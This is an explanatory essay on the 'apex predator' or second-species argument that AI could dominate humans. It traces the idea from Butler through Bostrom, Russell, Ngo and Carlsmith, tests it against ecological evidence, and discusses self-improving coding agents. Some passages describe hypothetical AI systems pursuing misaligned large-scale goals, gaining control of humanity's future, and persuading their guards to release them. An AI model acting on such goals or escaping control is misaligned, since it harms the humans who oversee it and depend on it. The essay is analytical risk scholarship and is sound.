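# The "apex predator" argument: whether software engineers could create a species that dominates humans

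## What the argument says and where it comes from

The apex predator argument holds that software engineers could build machines that come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. In ecology, an apex predator is an animal at the top of its food chain, one that no other species regularly hunts. The comparison concerns rank, not diet. Here, one group dominates another if its aims prevail whenever the two groups' aims conflict. Dominance does not require killing. Humans dominate gorillas, for example, even though some people work to conserve them.

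Versions of this worry were in the news in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced the latest round to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from its rival Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend), then gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In the same month, Brown (2026) reported similar warnings from inside the industry in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. These exchanges are mostly about extinction, which is a much stronger claim than dominance, so doubting extinction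 is not enough to answer the apex predator argument.

### Six premises and a conclusion

According to the argument, machines that program themselves will acquire values, look down on humans and turn on them, much as humans have turned on other animals. It contains at least six claims, and a person can accept several while rejecting the rest.

1. Humans dominate other species through intelligence, rather than through strength, speed or numbers.
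2. Engineers can build machines that improve themselves beyond their makers' design. Such a machine changes its own code or training, or does the work of building its successor. "Self-programming" covers all of these.
3. These machines will have values of their own: stable tendencies to prefer some outcomes, which the makers did not intend and which guide behaviour in new situations.
4. The machines will give humans little regard.
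5. They will act against humans.
6. They will have the power to prevail.

The conclusion is that engineers could create something that stands to humans as humans now stand to other animals.

Premise 1 is about history, and the others are forecasts. The history makes premise 6 believable, because if intelligence put humans at the top, greater intelligence might put something else there. Premise 2 explains how machines would gain that intelligence, and premises 3 to 5 explain why they would oppose people. The argument applies only to a machine that is very capable, has a reason to oppose people, and cannot easily be unplugged.

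"Little regard" in premise 4 can mean contempt, a judgement that humans are inferior and deserve what they get. It can also mean indifference, where human interests count for little in what the machine does but the machine makes no judgement of humans. The popular version of the argument relies on contempt, but most of the careful versions need only indifference, which is much easier to imagine in a machine.

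Saying that engineers *could* create such a machine requires only that the six premises might all be true together, while predicting that they *will* requires each premise to be likely. People on both sides switch between these two claims, and an objection that refutes the prediction may not rule out the possibility.

### Agents, training and superintelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent. The same model becomes one when someone gives it a web browser, a payment card and the instruction to arrange a trip. It then takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step until it has the tickets. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) similarly defines machines as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives.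 That definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling, and it doesn't specify the objectives.

Whether those objectives match what the makers wanted depends on training. To build a modern AI model, engineers set up a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and write a program that adjusts the weights automatically. They do not write out the model's behaviour line by line.

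The first stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training program then calculates an error, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that did come next. The error is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and about 6.9 when *p* is one in a thousand. The program shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error, and it repeats this over trillions of words. A network cannot predict text well without learning much of what the text is about, so it learns facts, programming languages, patterns of reasoning, and the ways in which people describe wanting things.

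In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a faulty program, and each attempt receives a score. The score may come from a human rater, another model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check, such as whether the repaired program runs. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the tasks take many steps, this stage turns a text predictor into something much more like an agent.

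Engineers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but they never type in a goal that the finished model must hold. They get whatever inside the network produces the good scores. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo therefore argues that the scoring rule should be understood as a tool for shaping an agent's motivations, not as a specification of the goals the designers want. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities.) Premise 3 depends on this point, which does not imply that the resulting motivations will be bad, only that the makers have to find out what they are.

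Superintelligence means a system better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth is essential because a pocket calculator already outperforms everyone at arithmetic. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, uses nearly the same definition and treats superintelligence as still hypothetical.

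*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, distinguishes two ways a machine might exceed humans. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind, which may not arrive at a single human insight even after running at enormous speed for a thousand years. Vinge thought that most speculation concerned the weak kind, and that even this kind would be hard to confine. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has, in effect, years to compose the "helpful advice" that leads them to open the door.

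### The phrase "apex predator"

The phrase "apex predator" comes from a critic of the argument, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times on 25 June 2016, Crawford called the alarm over superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by existing software. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing, Crawford wrote that for the affluent white men who dominate the discussion, perhaps the biggest threat is "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". Crawford shortened this to "an AI apex predator" in a tweet, reposted by the account pennmkse, that also treated the fear as misplaced.

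Nobody seems to have documented an earlier use of the phrase for AI, which is weak evidence that Crawford coined it, but similar phrases were in circulation. In July 2014 the physicist Louis Del Monte told Business Insider that "the top species will no longer be humans, but machines". He added that machines "might view us the same way we view harmful insects", according to schwit1's post on the technology site Slashdot, *By 2045 'The Top Species Will No Longer Be Humans'*. This is closer to the popular form of premise 4 than most of what philosophers and computer scientists have written. But Del Monte's reason was that humans are unstable, start wars and own weapons, so a machine that saw humans this way would be treating them as a hazard rather than despising them.

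### From Butler to the second species

The idea is much older than the phrase "apex predator". Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them in "the supremacy of the earth". He compared the development of machines to natural selection in animals, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concluded that in the course of ages "we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

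The judgement of inferiority is Butler's own, not one he attributes to the machines, which he describes as free of jealousy, avarice and ambition. They keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and on the whole treat them kindly, because they need humans to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Butler saw that this kindness would last only until machines could reproduce without help. He called that prospect very remote, although he noticed that machinery was already making machinery. The only hostility in the letter is towards the machines, in a closing call for "war to the death" against every one of them. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Russell finds him undecided about the same question in *Erewhon*, his later novel in which a society destroys its machines.

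Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and improve their thinking by talking to one another. Citing Butler's novel, he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another broadcast that year, which Russell quotes, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. He added that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", without considering what the machines might feel.

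The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the step that became premise 2. He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would surpass humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was hopeful about this and opened by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Later writers often quote his remark that it would be the last invention humans need ever make. They tend to omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Barrat includes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be docile. His longtime assistant told Barrat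 that he later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway but avoided discussing its worst consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, named physical extinction as one possible result, and doubted that it was the most frightening one. He pointed to the many ways humans relate to animals as a guide to the other possibilities. This is a more honest use of the comparison than most, because those relations include pets, livestock, laboratory mice, protected species and many creatures that people never think about.

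Bostrom gave the comparison its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. Bostrom noted that humans have one advantage gorillas never had: "we get to make the first move".

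Russell had used the gorilla comparison in the magazine essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), and in *Human Compatible* he named the difficulty the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Some ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and Russell remarks, in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". Unlike the apex predator argument, the gorilla problem is a question rather than a prediction, and Russell believes that engineers can answer it by designing machines differently.

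Russell also dismisses the Hollywood theory of a spontaneously evil machine consciousness as "just silly" in the 2016 essay. His account of the real danger comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who set a machine to work and cannot easily interfere with it had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. On this account, the conflict begins with a badly chosen purpose and a machine that is very good at achieving it, even if the machine has no opinion of humans.

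Ngo's second species argument, in *AGI safety from first principles*, is the most carefully staged of these versions. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those things and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo's claim is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

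- people build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
- those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
- the goals are misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and trade off against human goals;
- the development of such AIs leads to their gaining control of humanity's future.

This list differs from the six premises in several ways. The comparison with other species appears only in the introduction, as a reason to take intelligence seriously, and is not a premise. Self-programming is one of several ways in which AIs might pass from human level to superintelligence. Nothing on the list matches premise 4 if that premise means contempt. Ngo's argument instead requires that the goals be large in scale, a condition the popular version leaves out. This condition matters because a machine with odd values that concern only the tidiness of one warehouse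 would not threaten human dominance.

Other writers argue that AI could destroy humans without hating them. In 2015, according to Undark, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to an anthill on the site of a dam, which the engineers flood without caring and perhaps without noticing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likens AIs to an invasive species and says they would need to be no more genocidal than a homeowner who clears ants from the lawn. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw the danger in rivalry, which does not require one side to look down on the other. In a passage collected in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he expects conflict wherever two species both want to be the dominant one.

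The popular version of the argument, in which machines come to regard humans as inferior, is unusual and one of the harder versions to defend. It requires machines to have a particular attitude, while the other versions need only a badly chosen goal or a shared want. Showing that machines will never feel contempt would refute the popular version but barely affect Ngo's and Russell's.

### What happens when the premises multiply

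An argument with many premises can feel stronger than it is. Suppose someone gives each of the six premises a 90% chance of being true, and the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the odds of the others. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. A person can therefore consistently find every premise likely and still think that at least one is probably false. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who likes the second species argument and often uses it when there is time for only two sentences, admits in a passage quoted by AI Impacts that it is "very far from airtight logic".

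The calculation is easy to misuse, however, because the premises are not independent. A machine that can redesign itself (premise 2) is more likely to have the power to prevail (premise 6). If its values differ from what its makers intended (premise 3), it is more likely to give human interests little weight and to act against them (premises 4 and 5). If the six premises were always true or false together, and each had a 90% probability, the probability that all were true would also be 90%. At the other extreme, if no two premises could be false together, the six 10% chances of failure would add up to 60%, leaving a 40% probability that all were true. Assigning 90% to each premise is therefore compatible with an overall probability anywhere from 40% to 90%, and assigning 80% to each is compatible with anything from zero to 80%.

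The correct procedure is to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and then to multiply:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and each later premise 95% if the earlier ones are true, arrives at about 62% for all of them together. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks the four claims of the second species argument by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent machines, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that the machines' goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that the machines will be agents with large-scale goals, and he concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on human psychology.

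The product also covers only one route to the conclusion. Human engineers might build a superintelligent machine even if machines never learn to improve themselves. Humans might also lose control without any machine setting out to act against them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an economy in which covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines gradually becomes more profitable than growing food. Humans protest but have no economic or political power left, and most of those who remain starve or die of other side effects.

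Routes like this raise the overall chance that humans lose control. If there is a 26% chance that all six premises hold, and a 10% chance that humans lose control in some other way if they don't, the overall chance is about a third. The 10% is only for illustration, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Ngo lists misuse and structural change, such as more concentrated economic power, among the other dangers, but gives the arguments about structural change little credence until someone has explored them much more thoroughly.

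## Species, predators and dominance: how far the comparison holds

Premise 1, that humans dominate other species through intelligence, is the only one of the six with a historical record, so it is the only one biologists can already check. Their findings cast doubt on whether humans are literally apex predators, but much less on the claim about dominance.

### Whether AI systems could be a species

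Biologists disagree about what a species is. The usual textbook definition, which the biologist Ernst Mayr made standard in the 1940s, is a group of populations whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. That definition does not work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, or for fossils, whose mating nobody can observe. Other biologists therefore define a species as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants that evolves separately from other lines.

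An AI model fits the interbreeding definition of a species badly. A model is a file of weights, and it has no offspring unless somebody makes them. The nearest thing to breeding is merging, in which engineers average the weights of two models and sometimes get a model with skills from both. Merging usually works only if the two models descend from the same original, which is loosely similar to the way a horse can't breed with a cow. The running copies of a single model are more like clones, because they have the same weights and differ only in the text they are processing.

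A family of models, meaning the successive versions that a company releases under one name, comes closer to being a lineage, but it is a species in a loose sense at best. A new version often starts from random weights and takes only training data, code and methods from its predecessor. These also travel between companies, because engineers change jobs, laboratories publish techniques, and text from one company's model ends up in the training data of another's. This mixing is too frequent to say that each family evolves separately. It does not by itself rule out calling a family a species, since bacteria also swap genes between lines and biologists still give them species names.

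The argument depends very little on the word "species", which both Ngo and AI Impacts, in its summary of the argument, put in quotation marks. It requires a group of agents that end up on the same side when their aims conflict with human aims. Belonging to one species does not guarantee this. Humans have fought each other throughout their history, and shepherds work with sheepdogs. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations. Copies of one model may share tendencies more closely than any two people do, because their weights are identical, but two copies working for rival firms have opposing instructions. Calling the machines a "second species" obscures the question of whether they would take the same side by assuming that they would.

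### What humans eat and what they kill

Ecologists place an animal in the food web by its trophic level, which measures how many feeding steps separate it from the plants or algae at the bottom. Plants have level 1. For any animal, the level is one more than the average level of its food, weighted by quantity:

trophic level = 1 + Σ(Qᵢ × TLᵢ) / ΣQᵢ

Here Qᵢ is the quantity of food *i* in the diet and TLᵢ is that food's trophic level. A cow eats only plants, so its level is 2. An animal that ate half plants and half cow would have a level of 1 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.5. Carnivorous apex predators, such as polar bears and killer whales, reach levels up to 5.5.

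Bonhommeau, Dubroca and colleagues (2013) first calculated the figure for humans in *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, using United Nations records of the food supply in 176 countries from 1961 to 2009. The median for 2009 was 2.21, about the same as for pigs and for the anchoveta, a small South American anchovy. A diet of four-fifths plants and one-fifth meat from grazing animals would give 1 + (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2.2. The figure ranged from 2.04 in Burundi, where plants made up 96.7% of the diet, to 2.57 in Iceland, where meat and fish made up half. The records count wasted food as eaten, but even Iceland's figure is so far below the polar bear's that no plausible correction for waste would close the gap.

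The palaeontologist Peter Roopnarine objected that diet does not capture what humans do to ecosystems, and that fishing fleets take animals from high up the marine food web. In *Reply to Roopnarine*, Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2014) partly agreed. The fish people catch have an average trophic level of about 3.1 to 3.3, so calculating from the catch instead of the whole diet would put humans above 4 at sea. They also distinguished two definitions of "apex predator". Most ecologists mean a species at the highest trophic levels that helps keep its ecosystem healthy. Some mean only a species with no predators of its own, which might include humans whatever they eat. Either way, Nieblas and colleagues attributed human impact to other causes, such as population size, pollution and changes in land use.

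*The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared human hunters and fishers with other predators by how much they kill rather than what they eat. It used 2,125 estimates of the share of an adult prey population that a predator kills in a year. According to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015), people take adult fish at 14 times the rate of other marine predators and kill large carnivores at 9 times the rate of other predators. People kill plant eaters such as deer at about the same rate as other predators do. The paper concluded that humans function as an unsustainable "super predator".

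Bonhommeau rejects that label. He told Live Science, in *Are humans at the top of the food chain?*, that a predator eats what it kills, whereas people kill a great deal that they never eat, including the 10% to 20% of fishing catches that are thrown back. He and his colleagues prefer "super-consumer". The disagreement is about the word, since the measurements of trophic level and kill rate are compatible. For example, a nation of vegetarians that poisoned every wolf in its territory would have a trophic level of 2 and a very high kill rate.

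A later paper, *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023), uses "predator" even more broadly, counting any removal of an animal from the wild, including live capture. It found that people use 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species with suitable records, only about 55% of them for food. On land, people take far more species as pets than as food. Humans use 5 to 300 times as many vertebrate species as the other wide-ranging predators in the comparison do across the same territory. Calling the buyer of a caged parrot a predator stretches the term a long way, but the count is a fair measure of something closer to dominance, because it shows how many kinds of animal humans can use for their own purposes.

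Humans may once have been apex predators in the strict sense. Live Science describes a review by Miki Ben-Dor and colleagues, who argue from stomach acidity, body fat and the nitrogen in ancient remains that humans lived mostly on meat for around two million years, until about 12,000 years ago. Humans then moved down the food chain as the largest prey disappeared and people learned to process more plants. If the review is right, human control over other species grew fastest while humans were moving down the food chain. A high place in the food chain therefore cannot be the source of that control, and the fact that a machine does not eat does not rule out its dominance.

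### Dominance, displacement and extinction

A weaker group can be dominated, displaced (losing space, food or numbers) or driven to extinction. These outcomes do not always occur together, though discussions of AI often treat them as one. Humans dominate cattle as thoroughly as almost any animal, yet cattle are more abundant than almost any large wild animal has ever been. A species can also die out without anyone intending it harm, as many island birds did after ships brought rats.

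Humans and their livestock have displaced wild mammals on an enormous scale. Ron Milo's laboratory estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in 1850 and weigh about 60 million now, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Over the same period, the total weight of humans grew by roughly 700% and that of domesticated mammals by 400%, reaching a combined 1.1 billion tonnes or so. Wild mammals made up around half of all mammal weight in 1850 and about 5% in 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025). Our World in Data puts livestock at 59% of mammal weight and humans at 36%.

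Whether hunting or taking land did more of this harm depends on how the harm is measured. By weight, hunting did more. Marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 140 million tonnes lost. Milo attributes the marine losses to industrial hunting, mainly in the middle of the twentieth century. But this measure gives whales a huge share of the total and barely reflects losses among small animals such as mice and frogs. Subtracting marine mammals from the totals leaves about 70 million tonnes of wild land mammals in 1850 and 20 million today, and on land the causes are different.

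For biodiversity more broadly, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two causes of loss, so that a cause could not rank highly just because more people had studied it. On land, changes in land use ranked first, well ahead of direct exploitation. These changes were mostly the spread of crops and livestock and more intensive farming. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first. Across all environments, land and sea use ranked ahead of exploitation, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Exploitation" also includes logging, so it does not measure hunting alone. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*,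 warn that such rankings have little use in conservation and may mislead policymakers. This report uses them only to show that taking land is a major cause of loss in its own right, which is not in dispute.

*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 plant and animal extinctions from the past 500 years. Most of the lost species lived only on islands, where the most common cause was invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought with them. Most threatened species today live on mainlands and face habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens also found that extinction rates in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined, partly because people have worked to save species. This decline counts against the idea that a dominant species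 inevitably wipes out the rest.

The apex predator argument requires only that human wishes tend to prevail when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, an observation AI Impacts uses to state the second species argument. It does not depend on the extinctions or the displacement. But how people harm animals still matters for judging what machines might do. People hunt mostly because they want something from the animal, such as its meat, oil or company, and it is hard to think of anything comparable that a machine would want from a human body. Taking land is a more plausible model, since a farmer who drains a marsh wants the field and is indifferent to the frogs. Killing large carnivores is another possible model, since people often kill lions because the lions threaten them or their livestock, and a machine might similarly treat humans as a threat.

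### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

AI Impacts collects several objections to the claim that intelligence made humans dominant. One is that intelligence and dominance do not correlate among other animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it's hard to name any sense in which they have dominated moths. Carlsmith makes the same point by noting that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice.

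These examples refute the idea that dominance rises steadily with intelligence. But dominance might appear only past some threshold, for instance when a species can plan together, make complex tools and build on what earlier generations learned. Elephants and chimpanzees would then fall below the threshold along with moths and mice, and their greater intelligence would bring them little extra dominance. This account fits the facts, but humans are the only living species above the threshold, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of intelligence from that of speech, hands or the stable climate of the past 12,000 years.

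Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, extends the objection by asking how long lineages last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The survivors of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, unfussy about food and able to shelter, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites research finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

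This is good evidence against treating intelligence as the key to survival in general. It is weaker evidence against premise 1, because a species can survive for a very long time without dominating others, as horseshoe crabs have, and Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. The handicap of a large brain also doesn't carry over to machines, since copying a model takes minutes and involves no pregnancy or weaning.

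The calculator objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Calculators are good at arithmetic but dominate no one, so anyone making the argument has to specify which abilities count. Carlsmith usefully limits it to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world when done very well. His examples, which don't include arithmetic, are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military, business and political strategy. An AI system that excelled at one of these tasks and failed at the others would be a harder case, and the comparison with animals doesn't help decide how many a system would need to master to dominate humans.

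Culture is a more serious rival explanation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to knowledge they inherit from one another. He has collected cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people had fed themselves for generations. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, says that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

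The timing supports Henrich. By Klotz's dates, *Homo sapiens* existed for some 290,000 years before anyone farmed, then took only about 10,000 more to build nuclear weapons. Most of the human advance over other mammals is even more recent, as the figures since 1850 show. In that period, people gained more knowledge and equipment, and more of them could cooperate in using it, but their brains did not become several times better.

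But the ability to take part in a growing culture seems to depend on intelligence, since chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little. Darimont and colleagues (2023) use both intelligence and culture to explain how the human niche grew so large. They argue that unusual cognition and cooperation made advanced hunting technology possible, and global trade then carried the effects everywhere. On this view, intelligence was necessary for human dominance but not sufficient, and culture multiplied its effect.

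Machines could acquire the multiplier too. As Carlsmith replies, non-human agents can also form groups and use and invent technology. They would have some advantages, since engineers can duplicate them and can move information between them far more easily than between brains. A person needs about two decades to absorb an education, while a new copy of a model has everything the original learned. Much of what the original learned was human culture, from the text used for pretraining, so if cultural knowledge is the source of human power, people are already giving machines a large part of it.

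Some of what earlier generations left behind does not fit into text, including factories, property, legal authority and people's trust in each other. Reading about a power station does not give a machine control of one. The culture objection therefore does not remove the general worry, but it makes the cleverness of a single machine matter less than what many cooperating machines could build and how much of the existing world people would put under their control. Carlsmith admits that his slogan about caution with more intelligent agents might mislead on this point, and says that a full account would need more detail about groups, technology and economic exchange.

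### Extinctions caused by less intelligent species

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics in Montreal and a vice president of Google, raise a different biological objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They dispute the assumption that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct. They know of no case apart from humans, and argue that there are plenty of cases of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

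Richards and colleagues list how one species has driven another extinct: by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They conclude that current AI fits none of these, in part because it depends on humans for its energy and hardware. They also object to ranking species at all, because ecological relationships form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom. When biologists speak of dominance among animals, they usually mean a relationship between individuals of the same species.

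The Devonian example shows that a species can exterminate others without intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that intelligence also gives a species that power. If anything, this makes extinction look easier, since it can happen without anyone intending it. The example has little bearing on dominance, because plants have no aims that could prevail over those of fish.

The list of routes weakens the animal comparison more, because anyone who uses the comparison has to say which route machines would take, instead of treating extinction as something that simply happens to the less intelligent party. Machines could still take one of these routes. Farmers can fairly be said to compete with wild mammals for resources, and a group of machines with large-scale goals and industrial equipment could compete for land and energy too. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if mining, shipping,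 power stations and chip factories were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous or a drain on resources. Their disagreement with Russell or Ngo is then about whether such an economy is likely, which can't be settled with evidence from biology.

Nature has no single ranking of species with humans at the top. Human dominance, in the sense used here, is a relationship with particular species, and its extent varies. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, with poor results. They have much more control over animals like gorillas, which are large, conspicuous and slow to breed. Humans share those traits, so a more capable rival might find humans easier to dominate than rats. Unlike gorillas, however, humans could notice the danger in advance and organise against it.

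The objection therefore defeats a crude form of the comparison, in which all living things rank by intelligence and the higher exterminate the lower. Some popular versions of the apex predator argument take this form, but Premise 1 doesn't have to. A more defensible version is that one species acquired an unusual combination of abilities, and the survival of many others now depends on its decisions, whether or not it wishes them harm.

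### Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution

Even if premise 1 is true in that form, we may not learn much about machines from it. Carlsmith finds the argument from chimpanzees suggestive, but he thinks its most important flaw is that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to direct human evolution. Engineers, by contrast, will control many aspects of the process that produces intelligent machines, such as the training data, which behaviour earns a high score, what equipment the machines can reach and whether anyone releases them.

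Domestic animals may be a better comparison in this respect, because breeders steered the evolution of dogs and cattle and, on the whole, got docile animals that serve human purposes. But these animals never came close to human abilities, so a breeder's mistakes were easy to correct. Humans did surpass chimpanzees, but no one steered human evolution. AI might combine steering with a successor that surpasses its makers, and natural history offers no example of that combination. People who find either comparison obviously right are usually considering only the part that fits AI.

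Carlsmith does not think that engineers' ability to steer removes the worry. He says it is a substantially further question whether their control will be good enough to produce the outcomes they want, and he finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Both processes select for results without directly specifying the motives that result.

He also takes the comparison seriously for reasons that have little to do with chimpanzees. Human planning, learning, communication and cooperation have given people deliberate control over their surroundings to a degree no other species has approached. His examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open-pit copper mine in Utah. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the upper limit for such abilities. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and depends on neurons that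 fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a computer chip can run through about two billion cycles a second. That contrast exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, since a large model needs many billions of operations to produce one word, but it shows that machines are not bound by the same physical constraints.

Carlsmith draws a modest conclusion from this. He thinks the arrival of human abilities was a very big event even on the scale of the Earth's history, and that anyone who releases much more of the same force into the world should expect dramatic effects and wonder how well people will control them. He would say the same about a new biological species with superhuman abilities. His report uses the comparison only as background and does not rely on it in the argument that follows.

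Engineers have a great deal of say in the design of today's models, whereas chimpanzees had none in how humans evolved. How reassuring this difference is depends on how long humans keep directing the design, because engineers would have less say in a model that another model had built.

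## Machines that program themselves

"Self-programming" covers editing code, shaping training and building a successor, which have little in common technically. How much influence engineers would keep over a machine-built model depends on which part of the work the machine did. Machines have edited their own code and supplied their own training material for years, so the dispute over premise 2 is mostly about whether AI systems can take over research and whether the people who started it would then lose control of its progress.

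### Code, training and successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) is a program that edits its own code. An older proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful, which is almost never possible in practice. The 2025 system uses trial and error instead. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools for reading and changing files. A language model proposes a new feature based on the record of a task the agent failed, and the agent adds that feature to its own program. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

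After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent made edits, and it reached 39% on SWE-bench. The gap between the two versions is a small, direct sign of recursion, because agents that had become better programmers also made better edits. But each run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so the comparison rests on very few runs.

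The language model inside the agent never changed. All the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole. There is presumably a limit to how much such changes can add to a fixed model.

Training changes the model itself. A model ordinarily has no say in its training material, but it has more influence when it trains on its own output. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Language models do something similar when they train on their own successful attempts at a task. Engineers still supplied AlphaGo Zero's training program, scoring rule and network design.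 Its progress slowed as it got stronger, and it never became good at anything except Go.

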